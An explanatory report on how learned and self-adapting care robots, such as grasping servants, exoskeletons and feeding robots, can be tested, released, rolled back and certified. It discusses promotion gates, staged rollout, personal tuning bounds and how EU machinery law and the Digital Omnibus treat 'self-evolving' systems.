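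A *promotion gate* is a rule for deciding from test results whether to release a new version. Qin and colleagues' gate ran the old and new versions for 30 simulated episodes each and accepted the new one if its average score was no more than 10% lower. The gate rejected all 12 candidates that they had deliberately damaged, but this was almost certain because the damage lowered the score by at least 16%. The results for undamaged candidates are more informative. The gate rejected 22.5% of them, with rates ranging from 0% to 50% between runs.

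Thirty episodes also provide little evidence about rare harm. A gripper that never closes on a hand in 30 trials might still do so in nearly one trial in ten. A gate that compares each version only with the previous one also allows a slow decline. Five successive updates that each lose 10% would all pass, and the fifth would score 41% below the version the laboratory certified. Also comparing every candidate with the certified version would prevent this.

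Checking the results repeatedly during testing can also make an update look better than it is. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated comparisons between two equally good policies, applying a standard statistical test after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200. Stopping at the first favorable result led to promoting a version that was no better, and this happened in 16.1% of runs, about three times the intended rate. Fixing the number of trials beforehand, or using a test that allows for repeated checks, avoids this error. In the same paper, one version's lead of five percentage points disappeared with further testing. A manufacturer that trains eight versions and picks the one with the highest score should expect that score to be partly due to luck.

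Running the new policy in the background while the old one controls the arm tests the update without endangering anyone. Both policies receive the same images, and a computer records what the new one would have done. This works well for a person detector, because the correct answer for each image is the same whichever version controls the arm. For a grasping policy, it works only for the first moments. If the old policy moves the wrist right when the new one would have moved it left, the camera then shows a situation that the new policy would not have created. The test can therefore compare which bottle each version chooses, but it reveals little about whether the new grip would have held.

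### Staged release and rollback

The survey *Physical AI* recommends verifying after each update that the robot has retained its previous capabilities. It also recommends starting high-risk tasks in simulation or restricted workspaces, widening physical operation gradually, and keeping earlier versions for rollback.

Suppose the new grasping policy closes on someone's fingers once per 1,000 robot-days. If the manufacturer sent it to all 10,000 homes at once, this would happen about ten times a day. If the manufacturer first sends it to 100 homes for a week, the chance of at least one incident is about 50%, but if people report only one incident in five, the chance of at least one report is 13%. Another two weeks in 1,000 homes would bring about 14 incidents and a 94% chance of at least one report. The manufacturer would then probably stop the release after about 15 incidents, compared with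 210 if all the robots had received the update at the start of those three weeks. A fault that appears once per million robot-days would most likely pass through both stages unnoticed.

It is hard to choose which homes should get an update first. A bad grip would hurt healthy volunteers less, but they also pull their hands away faster, so updating their homes first reveals less about how the robot will affect the frail people who get the update later. Automatic reports of grip force and cage interventions help because they don't depend on anyone remembering to complain.

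Rollback restores the previous version when a new one performs badly. In the same 12 trials with damaged candidates, Qin and colleagues let every version through and rolled back whenever the score fell more than 15% below its recent level. This caught nine of the 12 and never rolled back without cause, but it missed all three in one of the four runs, where losses of 6% to 13% stayed within the limit. A stricter limit would catch more but also undo good updates. Qin and colleagues also point out that the old version may no longer suit surroundings that have changed since its training. Because rollback cannot undo an injury, updates should still have to pass a gate first.

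### Approval in advance

Regulators of other products have dealt with software updates for longer than robot standards committees. In the United States, a December 2022 law lets medical device makers include a *predetermined change control plan* when they apply for approval. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Without a plan, the manufacturer must decide whether a software change needs a new application, and the FDA publishes guidance on how to do so.

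For the grasping robot, a plan might permit up to four retrainings a year to improve the handling of cups, plates and bottles under 1 kg. Each retraining would require an unchanged cage, 3,000 trials in which the robot never grips the dummy hand, and a success rate in each category no lower than the certified version's. The update would then go through the staged release described above. Knives and ovens would stay outside the plan. This approach suits learned policies well because the new behavior only has to pass tests chosen before the results are seen, and nobody has to work out what changed inside the network.

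The plan depends on those tests, and the more unacceptable versions they screen, the more likely they are to let one through. If a test passes an unacceptable version 5% of the time, and a manufacturer submits 12 such versions over three years, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. ISO 13482 also has no authority that could accept a plan. A certifier could agree to one by contract, but its agreement would not have the legal force of the FDA's.

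UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, governs how vehicle makers manage software updates. A manufacturer needs a certified system for recording which software each vehicle runs, determining whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, and protecting the update from tampering. For over-the-air updates, the vehicle must have enough power to finish the update and be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state if installation fails.

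Robots could adopt most of this easily. A care robot should install updates only when parked with an empty gripper, and never while supporting someone. The regulation would also give investigators a reliable record of which version was running when an accident happened. But it mainly controls the update process and does not specify how many trials a new grasping policy must pass, so it complements a change control plan and cannot replace one.

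### Safety arguments that follow the robot

A *dynamic safety case* links each claim in the safety argument to evidence that the manufacturer keeps collecting after sale. Suppose the argument for the grasping robot assumes that the cage intervenes at most twice per 100 fetches, but the average rises to five after the update. The software marks the assumption as false, together with every claim that rests on it, and the engineers have to repair the argument or withdraw the update. A dynamic safety case comes closest to restoring change impact analysis, since it traces the effects of a change through the argument even when nobody can trace them through the network. But it fails for hazards that nobody wrote an assumption about.

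The newest proposals also link the evidence to what the robot is allowed to do. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) suggest testing the AI model, then the whole robot, and finally authorizing one robot for one kind of task at one site. They work for Wybe Labs, which is developing the certification and authorization schemes that ARC would use. Robots that change only through controlled updates could reach the same level of autonomy as robots with frozen policies, while those that learn on site would have a lower maximum. Evidence from a care home would not count toward permission to work in a private household, so a staged release that began in institutions would have to start again in homes.

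ARC requires 400 supervised hours for one intermediate level, with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in total. This is weak evidence, because a robot with one intervention in 400 hours could have a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the limit. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as proposals without empirical validation.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, add *delta management*, which measures how far a robot has moved from its certified state. They define a certified region B of acceptable system states and a distance Δ(t) from the robot's current state S(t) to the nearest point of B. The distance is zero while the robot stays inside B. Because B changes only through recertification, small losses add up instead of becoming part of a new baseline.

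In practice the distance has four parts: changes in the model, its tested abilities, its performance at work, and its surroundings. The surroundings can change without any update. If the owner of a grasping robot moves to a darker home full of glassware, the robot is the same, but the evidence behind its certification no longer applies. ARC-2 then calls for recertification or a revised statement of where the robot may work. For the other three parts, ARC-2 would restrict the robot automatically when the deviation passed a limit, but a person would have to approve any extension of its permissions. A confirmed failure would become a compulsory test in the next certification.

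ARC-2 also separates withdrawing permission from stopping, much as the approved exits for a lift do. A robot that lost permission partway through a lift would first bring the patient to a supported position and ask for a qualified person. Eide and Holt leave open whether this mechanism needs a performance level. Under ISO 13482's definition, it probably does need one during a lift, because a failure would immediately increase the risk of a fall.

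No trial has tested any of this. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can yet calculate Δ(t) as a single number, and that they have no data for setting the limits. A small distance could also hide a large danger. If a grasping policy behaves like its predecessor in 9,999 fetches but grips a person's hand in the next, the distance between the two policies would be close to zero by any average measure. A fixed certified baseline is still worth adopting, and manufacturers can do that today by keeping the certified version and testing every later version against it.

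## What changes when a robot adapts to one person?

When a robot adapts to its user, its settings may change a little every day, which makes it harder to compare each version with the certified one.

There are good reasons to want such adaptation in care. *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* (Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues for personal settings partly because people's health, mobility and frailty differ more as they age. One person also changes, within a day as she tires and over years as an illness progresses. The participants in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) agreed that a feeding robot should learn their needs, such as how large to cut the food. They did not expect it to learn about their disabilities, although a safe force or reach often depends on those disabilities.

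### Three designs

In *profile choice*, the robot picks from settings that the laboratory tested in advance. A feeding robot with 12 combinations of speed and spoon angle needs 12 sets of tests. If all 12 combinations are safe for every intended user, how the robot chooses among them does not matter much.

In *bounded tuning*, the robot adjusts a few settings, such as how strongly a walking aid supports each step, within fixed bounds. In *weight updates*, the robot retrains its policy's neural network in the home.

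Some robots adapt to a person without learning during use. *GRACE* (2025) uses scores from a clinical assessment to predict how far someone can move, so a carer could set up the robot before the first meal. An assessor would then have to check how often the prediction is too high. Other robots only react to the person's movements. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) tested a frozen policy that follows the wearer's arm, with safety limits of 120 N of tool force and 20 kg·m/s of joint momentum. The force limit is almost seven times the 18 N at which Hao and colleagues ended their dressing trials.

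### Validating a range instead of a setting

Bounded tuning can fit a standard that requires all tests before sale, if the laboratory tests the whole permitted range. Suppose a woman with weak arms wears a powered elbow support. With her upper arm at her side and her forearm level, the weight of the forearm and hand turns the elbow downward with 2.5 newton-metres (N·m). A full 1 kg jug in her hand, 0.33 m from the elbow, adds 3.2 N·m. The motor supplies

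τ = g · W · sin q,

where W is the estimated total of 5.7 N·m, q is the elbow angle measured from a straight arm, and g is the gain, the share of the load that the motor carries. Over several weeks, the robot tunes g to her, anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8.

The danger depends on the gain and on whether she still has the jug. If she drops it, the motor keeps pushing for a moment as though it were there:

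| Gain | While she holds the jug | Just after she drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Motor carries 1.7 N·m, she carries 4.0 N·m | Her arm sinks with 0.8 N·m |
| 0.8 | Motor carries 4.6 N·m, she carries 1.1 N·m | Her arm jerks upward with 2.1 N·m |

Too much help is most dangerous at the highest gain with the jug gone, and too little help is most dangerous at the lowest gain with the jug full. The motor's torque rises in proportion to the gain, so every gain in between gives a result in between. Tests at the highest and lowest gains, each with the jug full and with it gone, therefore cover every gain the robot may later use. The laboratory assesses this whole range as the "design", and the robot's gain always stays within it.

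This reasoning fails if a software fault sets the gain to 8, so a separate circuit should limit the motor to 5 N·m whatever the gain. With this limit, the worst case is a straight arm, whose weight does not resist the motor. The motor then lifts the hand with a force of about 15 N, the weight of 1.5 kg. The manufacturer would have to show that the weakest intended user can hold that down. The draft second edition calls such a device a "low-power wearable robot", which ISO defines as one that its user can overpower.

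A torque limit does not protect a stiff joint. If arthritis stops the woman's elbow at 110°, even 2 N·m beyond that point could injure her, so a therapist might set a mechanical stop at 105°. COVR, a European project on robot safety testing, has a draft protocol for checking that an exoskeleton joint stays within a set range of movement by measuring its angle. At the lowest gain, she could spill a jug of hot water in her lap, and neither limit would prevent that. The check that keeps the gain above 0.3 may therefore be a safety function too.

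### What the draft second edition adds

The draft's clause on wearable robots fits this example fairly well. According to ISO's published contents list, it separately covers hazards caused by assistive forces (5.10), joint injuries from assistance that exceeds the range of motion (5.11), and unharmonized and uncoordinated motion (5.12), each with its own subclause on verification and validation. The torque limit addresses 5.10, and the mechanical stop addresses 5.11.

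Clause 5.12 is less than a page long, but it covers timing, which adaptation changes most often. A support that pushes up while its wearer lowers her arm is uncoordinated even at low torque. Timing is also harder to validate by testing only combinations of extreme values, because the worst moment for a push may lie in the middle of the permitted range. The laboratory then needs to test a grid of values across the range. Four parameters with five values each give 625 combinations, which take about 21 hours of walking at two minutes each.

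A machine might be able to do that, although no frail volunteer could. In May, ISO (2026) published methods for testing lower-limb wearable robots on a humanlike dummy robot. The methods measure how well the device assists, not whether it is safe, and they do not apply to devices that respond to muscle signals. The clause on wearable robots also excludes feeding robots and hoists, because they are not worn. In a draft standard for medical rehabilitation robots, IEC (2026) refers makers of both to the 2014 edition of ISO 13482.

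### Why weight updates do not fit

A policy with a million bounded weights has 2^1,000,000 combinations of minimum and maximum values. Even testing all of them would not show how the robot behaves at values in between, because its movements need not change steadily as any one weight rises. Bounding the weights also does not bound when the robot pushes. The torque limit and the mechanical stop still apply, but the robot's behavior within those limits remains untested.

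The experiment in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what can go wrong inside such limits. Instead of adjusting weights, language models wrote the control code for an elbow exoskeleton and revised it after feedback from its only wearer, a healthy 20-year-old man. A fixed program limited torque to 9 N·m and its rate of change to 55 N·m per second. It also monitored the joint angles and tried to cut the torque to zero after a fault.

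Five models each wrote code to control the exoskeleton in three lifting tasks. All the code passed automatic checks, but the man could not finish the task in 4 of the 15 first attempts, three times because the motor interfered as he lowered a dumbbell. After one round of feedback, he finished all 15. Across the tasks, activity in his biceps and triceps was 29% and 35% lower than without the exoskeleton. But when he dropped a 17.5 kg bag of water, the exoskeleton kept assisting him while running code from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also described some of the assistance as abrupt. The limits allow this because they let the motor go from zero to full torque in 0.16 s.

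Ma and colleagues changed the code only between trials, and an operator started each trial, so an engineer could have read and tested every version before the man used it. An engineer could not do this with a network that retrains itself during use.

### How much tuning helps

Lakmazaheri and colleagues studied ten healthy adults, averaging 72 years old, who walked on a treadmill with a motor-driven exoskeleton on each ankle. Over four sessions, a program tested 96 two-minute torque patterns on each person, searching for settings that let them walk faster with less energy. It adjusted four settings within fixed bounds "to ensure participant safety", including a peak torque between 10 and 60 N·m. Each person also had a lower maximum torque, based on what they had found comfortable, which the program could raise by 3 N·m at a time.

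With the tuned settings, participants walked 8% faster and used 19% less energy than with the device producing no torque. The gains over walking in ordinary shoes were smaller and could have been due to chance. The final session left out the generic setting to spare participants more walking, so the result shows that the assistance helped but not whether tuning improved it. Earlier studies cited by Lakmazaheri and colleagues found that personal settings saved 1.3 to 2 times as much energy as generic ones.

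Christou, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training*, compared tuned and untuned stiffness settings on a leg exoskeleton. Over two days, their program tuned the stiffness for each of six healthy people. It seemed to settle on different values for each person, but they followed the intended walking pattern no better with those values than with the untuned setting.

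Wearers can also do the tuning themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 healthy people adjusted the timing of a hip exoskeleton with a thumbstick. They took 11 minutes on average and then used 16.6% less energy than with zero torque. Their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride, but shifting a timing by as much as 8% made no significant difference to the energy they used. This favors letting wearers choose from a set of profiles. Two values for each of the four timings would give 16 profiles, and each participant would have one within 8% of their preference on every timing. This estimate is rough, because the effects of several shifts might add up and people also care about comfort.

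Robots that feed and dress people usually learn preferences instead of torques. In *Coloring Between the Lines*, Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) built a feeding robot whose planner must satisfy fixed constraints, such as avoiding collisions, and then chooses among the remaining plans by what the person likes. Anything the manufacturer has proved about all plans that meet the constraints therefore still holds for the plan the robot chooses, even if a language model does the learning. In a web study, 60 people preferred the personalized choices to unpersonalized ones.

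This extends the idea of a validated range from numbers to whole plans. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a preference. For example, the robot can learn whether to wait for an open mouth, a button press or no signal before giving a bite. For a man who swallows slowly, waiting for an open mouth is a safety measure, so the manufacturer should make it a fixed constraint.

The robot in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) changes its dressing speed when the user reports discomfort to a chatbot. An assessor could treat this as adjusting one number. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studied people with paralysis to learn how fast the robot should move, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay. The study excluded feeding and complex handovers, and a person controlled the arm remotely, so its results do not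 extend to physical care.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Result | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakmazaheri and colleagues | 10 healthy, over 65 | Ankle torque and timing | 19% less energy than zero torque | 10–60 N·m, bounds on timing |
| Schäfer and colleagues | 11 healthy | Hip timing | 16.6% less energy than zero torque | Peak torque of 12 N·m |
| Christou and colleagues | 6 healthy | Leg stiffness | No measurable gain over the untuned setting | 40 N·m |
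| Ma and colleagues | 1 healthy | Control code | 29% less biceps activity than without the device | 9 N·m, 55 N·m per second |
| Silver and colleagues | 60, online | Choice of plan | People preferred the personalized choices | Planning constraints |

### The person adapts too

People change how they move when a machine helps them. Lakmazaheri and colleagues measured how much the participants' step rate varied, since variation is high while someone is still learning to walk with a device. The variation was 95% above normal at first and still 42% above normal after about four hours of walking. Their fitted curve implies that it would take about ten hours to come within 10% of normal, but this is only a rough estimate because the curve fits individual measurements loosely. Younger adults need about three hours to adapt fully.

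In the experiment by Christou and colleagues, people did better on the second day with every setting, tuned or not. Their own learning improved their performance more than the program's tuning did. It also made settings harder for the program to compare, because a setting tried later may have seemed better only because the person had practiced.

An assessor therefore cannot treat the first day's results as permanent, even if the robot's settings never change. This supports Lee's view that safety depends on the relationship between robot and person. A person can also come to depend on a setting. If the woman with the elbow support has spent months at a gain of 0.8 and the robot suddenly returns to 0.3, she has to hold another 2.9 N·m with muscles that have done little of that work in the meantime.

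### Misleading feedback, slow drift and the wrong person

A robot that learns from its user's reactions learns correctly only if they mean what they seem to mean. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) notes that people with cognitive disabilities find it hard even to tell a feeding robot when to offer the next bite. A man with dementia may say "no" to every question in the late afternoon because he is tired, and the robot may infer that it is helping him too much. Measuring his movements instead of asking him does not fully solve this problem. Christou and colleagues expect noisier data from neurological patients than from healthy people, because the patients tire sooner and make more unintended movements.

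Even an attentive user may not notice slow drift. The *just noticeable difference* is the smallest change that a person can reliably perceive. Kim and Asbeck (2021), in *Just noticeable differences for elbow joint torque feedback*, measured values from about 0.1 N·m to 0.2 N·m in 14 people when the arm was still. They masked touch and pressure, which a wearer would normally also feel. If the elbow support raises its gain by 0.01 a day, each increase adds less than 0.06 N·m of motor torque. The woman might never notice a change, even though the gain rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over 50 days.

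The drift could also hide an illness. If the robot takes over more of the load as her muscles weaken, she can still pour her own tea, and her family has no reason to call a doctor. A designer can counteract this by penalizing settings that require more effort from the robot. Christou and colleagues did this with a program that looked for the least assistance that still kept the person close to the intended movement.

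A robot can also apply one person's settings to someone else. Participants in the social dining study wanted the robot to learn their voice so that it would not confuse them with others at the table. If a care home's shared robot starts 100 assisted tasks a day and recognizes people correctly 99% of the time, it will load the wrong settings about once a day. This may only be unpleasant if the laboratory has validated the range of settings for every intended user. It becomes dangerous when a limit was set for one person, such as the mechanical stop at 105°, and the next resident's elbow bends only to 90°.

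The draft second edition has a subclause on protection against unauthorized use (6.12.7), but a resident who receives her neighbor's settings is an authorized user. If the robot can't identify the person it is helping, it has no obviously cautious setting, because a low gain endangers one person and a high gain endangers another. It should require a carer to confirm the person's identity before it starts.

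### A test population of one

After adaptation, each robot has its own setting and a single user, so the laboratory has no representative sample to test. The manufacturer can test the range of settings or the adaptation procedure across many people, but a result for the group may not hold for the individual. Eight of the ten older walkers walked faster and used less energy over the same distance, but the changes in speed ranged from a 2.8% loss to a 14.7% gain, and one person used slightly more energy.

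The exoskeleton studies described here also recruited healthy people, who can complain, resist or step off the treadmill. The samples were small, which makes rare harm hard to detect. If a tuning procedure injured 1 wearer in 100, a study with ten participants would have a 90% chance of recording no injuries. The problem is worse for frail users, because there are also no recognized force limits for them.

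### Keeping adaptation within bounds

The most useful remedy is to limit how far a setting may move from the last value a person approved. Limiting daily change is not enough, because small steps add up. For example, an elbow support might adjust its gain by up to 0.1 in either direction from the approved value before a therapist had to approve any further change.

Personal ceilings need to come down as well as go up. Lakmazaheri and colleagues describe a rule for raising the torque ceiling as people get used to the exoskeleton. That made sense for healthy volunteers over a few weeks, but a ceiling that only rises is a hazard for someone whose bones are thinning.

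A log should record each change with its date, the old and new values, and the data that prompted it. Therapists can use the log to spot drift, and investigators need it after an accident because the robot's settings may have changed again by the time they arrive. A reset to the factory setting is useful after a software fault or a change of user. Because people come to depend on a setting, the robot should reset it in steps, or while the person is seated with empty hands.

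Periodic reassessment could combine these measures. Every three months, and after a fall or a hospital stay, a therapist could measure the woman's strength and range of motion, read the log, and set new bounds. Each review would produce a dated, approved version of the adapted robot, which continuous learning does not provide. The reviews would be expensive, however, because one hour per quarterly review for 10,000 robots comes to 40,000 hours a year, the work of about 25 full-time therapists.

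### The case for forbidding learning after sale

A standards committee could avoid all this by forbidding robots to learn once they are in use. Robots of one model would then stay identical, so when one showed a fault, the manufacturer would know to check the others. TR 5469 already takes this position for safety functions. The evidence that tuning a robot to its user beats a good fixed setting is also mixed, so users might lose less than advocates of adaptation expect.

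A ban on adaptation would keep the robot's settings fixed while the person's condition changed. A walking aid that suited a man with Parkinson's disease in March may push at the wrong moment by September. Someone would then have to adjust it by hand. A therapist can reach the same untested combinations of settings as a tuning program, so the manufacturer would still have to validate the range of settings.

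It makes more sense for a standard to allow only the adaptation that a laboratory can test. It could allow profile choice and bounded tuning, provided the robot cannot change its torque and joint-angle limits. It could forbid any robot that physically handles people from updating its own weights, which European law covers under the term "self-evolving behaviour". The robot could still record what its user needs and send the data to the manufacturer, which would train a new policy and test it before release like any other update.

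## How does European law treat robots that learn or are updated?

European law allows a robot to learn after sale, but it restricts what the robot may change and requires the manufacturer to assess the consequences beforehand. The main rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery and applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Unlike ISO 13482, the regulation is compulsory, so manufacturers may not sell a robot in the EU that fails its safety requirements.

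The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, such as washing machines, because other EU laws cover them. It does not define "household appliance", so the maker of a small servant robot might argue that its product is one. That argument would be much weaker for a robot that lifts or dresses people.

### Duties for machines that change

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must include in its risk assessment any hazards it can foresee arising later from the intended evolution of the machine's behavior. For an elbow support that tunes its gain between 0.3 and 0.8, the manufacturer must therefore assess the whole range, not just the factory setting.

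In this assessment, the manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the robot nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. Bounded tuning with a separate torque limit fits this rule well, but a robot that retrains its own network while handling people hardly fits it, because the manufacturer could not rule out hazardous changes to the weights.

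Robots with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their "defined task and movement space". A manufacturer can define the movement space with software limits on a map, but the task is harder to define for a robot that accepts any spoken instruction. Defining the task as "household help" would exclude almost nothing, while "fetching cups, plates and bottles under 1 kg" would exclude picking up knives, even if an update enabled the robot to do so.

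Someone must be able to correct such a robot at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, the robot must also communicate its planned actions in a way its operators can understand. This could help the woman with poor eyesight whose cup arrives 20 cm higher after an update, because the robot could tell her where to reach.

The regulation also requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving robots to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. For all machinery, a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years. After an accident, an authority could use these records to establish which version of a person detector was running and what it had detected. But the records are only for demonstrating conformity to an authority that requests them, so a therapist who wants to check for slow drift would need a separate log.

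A record of decisions may not explain a learned change either. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves after deployment, finds no agreed way to audit such a change. An audit needs to show what changed and how that affected the robot, which is easier when the change lies outside the network's weights, for example in code. An authority may also request the source code, but the regulation defines source code as software that humans can read and understand, which excludes a file of trained parameters.

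### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines and declare that they comply. The strictest rule requires manufacturers of products in Part A of Annex I to involve a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has authorized to assess products. Part A includes safety components and built-in systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers, certifiers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether it covers a network that is trained once and then frozen.

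The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term "self-evolving" covers frozen policies trained by reinforcement learning, because the unpredictability comes from the training, whether or not the training continues after sale. Intertek cites no court decision or official guidance, and it sells AI assessments, so it would benefit from this reading. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* uses the term more narrowly, for change after deployment, but it is a technical survey and does not interpret the regulation.

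In the signed text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the recitals explain the legislators' reasons and give some support to both readings. Recital 54 justifies the third-party assessment by the systems' data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. This favors the broad reading, because a frozen network also depends on its data and is just as opaque as one that is still learning.

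Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition because it can no longer learn, but arguably not the second, because engineers did not program its behavior in the ordinary sense. Falling outside the exemption would not by itself make the network self-evolving.

The rule's wording favors the narrow reading. If every trained network were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing to the phrase "using machine learning approaches". The regulation also links the term to hazards that arise as a machine's behavior evolves during its life, which makes little sense for a network that stays the same.

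The drafting history supports this reading, as the legislators apparently narrowed the category on purpose. *AI at work* reports that the Commission's 2021 proposal required a notified body to test AI components with safety functions, whether or not the systems evolved. By May 2022, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file was referring to AI with "self-determining and evolving behaviour", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI-driven machines*.

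The narrow reading is therefore better, but manufacturers cannot yet rely on it safely. The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the first chapters of the Commission's guide came out in autumn 2026. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be binding, so a court could still disagree with it.

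### A caged policy and a person detector

Suppose a servant robot has a frozen grasping and navigation policy, and a conventional laser scanner and braking program perform all its safety functions. The notified-body rule applies only to systems "ensuring safety functions", so under either reading the manufacturer can assess this robot without a notified body. Under the broad reading, the policy would still count as self-evolving, and the robot would have to meet the requirements on its task, movement space and correction.

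This works only if the cage provides the protection. If a manufacturer's risk assessment depends on a learned dressing policy pulling gently, the policy performs a safety function, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

A learned person detector that stops the robot clearly performs a safety function. If it keeps learning in the home, a notified body must assess it under both readings. If it is frozen, the answer depends on the reading and on whether a supplier sells it separately or the robot's manufacturer builds it in. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect people, and their makers may assess them themselves only if they follow harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonized standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested for use with a particular law. No such standard yet covers learned detectors, so a notified body would have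 to assess a frozen detector sold separately even under the narrow reading.

| System | Narrow reading: learning after sale | Broad reading: any trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy inside a conventional cage | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Notified body, until suitable standards exist | Notified body |
| Frozen person detector, built in by the robot's manufacturer | Manufacturer | Notified body |
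| Person detector that keeps learning | Notified body | Notified body |

The dispute therefore matters most for the third row. A detector that the manufacturer develops for its own robot is not a separate product, so Part B does not cover it, and the robot as a whole is on neither list. Under the narrow reading, a company could train a network to stop a patient lift, freeze the network and approve it without outside assessment. The lift itself would not require one either, because Part B includes devices for lifting people only where someone could fall more than 3 m.

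That result is hard to defend on safety grounds, because the same network would need outside assessment if a supplier sold it, and its mistakes would be just as dangerous either way. A cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body anyway, or buy a detector that has already passed outside assessment. Under Recital 54, a machine should not need recertification merely because it contains such a detector.

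### When an update counts as a new product

The regulation treats some changes after sale as a *substantial modification*. Whoever makes one takes on the duties of a manufacturer and has to assess the modified robot again. A change qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
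- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Digital changes count as well as physical ones, but a policy retrained to handle wet cups would probably not qualify, because the manufacturer planned the retraining. Under Recital 32, the original risk assessment should instead cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale.

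The definition of a substantial modification does not specify when the manufacturer must have foreseen a change. For example, a manufacturer might decide three years after the first sale to teach its robots to take dishes out of a hot oven. If planning the update shortly before release is enough, almost no manufacturer's update could be a substantial modification. Recital 32 suggests that the manufacturer must have foreseen the change by the time of sale. If so, the oven update would be a substantial modification if it required a heat sensor connected to the safety cage.

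The last condition makes the legal test much less sensitive than the technical checks an update needs. A new policy that makes the robot approach people dangerously more often increases an existing risk, but if the cage can still control that risk, the robot needs no new protective device and the change is not substantial. The manufacturer must still correct, withdraw or recall its robots immediately if it has reason to believe that they no longer meet the requirements, for example because an update makes them grip people's hands.

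The rule affects other companies more. A firm that installs its own grasping policy on a care home's robots could become their legal manufacturer, responsible for the technical documentation and a new conformity assessment. A private owner who does the same to a robot for personal use does not become its manufacturer.

A robot's adaptation to its user falls outside the definition if the manufacturer intended it. The law is less clear if the robot develops a dangerous behavior that nobody foresaw, because the regulation places the duties on the person who carries out the modification, and in this case no person modified the robot. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* also finds it unclear whether the manufacturer, the operator or the learning mechanism itself should be responsible for physical harm. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate, since it designed the learning process and ISO 13482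 already makes it responsible for the robot's autonomous decisions.

### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has detailed rules for high-risk systems, which include many AI safety components. These rules were originally going to apply directly to machinery, alongside the machinery regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. The Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later.

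The Omnibus moves the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in Section B, and these don't include the detailed high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

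The legislators' reason was that the two laws might overlap and that machinery is specific enough to need its own rules. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains the practical benefit: a manufacturer should not have to assess an AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another. This makes sense for robots because the distance at which a detector must recognize a person depends on the robot's speed and brakes, so one assessor should examine all three together.

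In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object that the change leaves workers in limbo. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the Act's safeguards. Recital 37 of the Omnibus supports their first point. It describes the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it, and lists provisions that let manufacturers combine the two sets of procedures.

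Ståhl and Romani's complaint about the delay is weaker, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products to 2 August 2028. Staying in Section A would not have covered machinery any earlier. They also overstate the gap when they say the machinery regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It lacks rules on matters such as data governance and bias, but its requirements for self-evolving behavior will apply from January 2027.

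Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a colleague and does not brake, and which keeps no record that could explain why. The machinery regulation requires a record of safety-related decisions only for self-evolving systems. If the forklift's network is frozen, the requirement applies only if a frozen network counts as self-evolving, which is still disputed.

The dispute may also affect the rules for 2028. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment. If that condition still applies, a manufacturer that builds a frozen detector into its robot could avoid the new AI requirements as well as assessment by a notified body.

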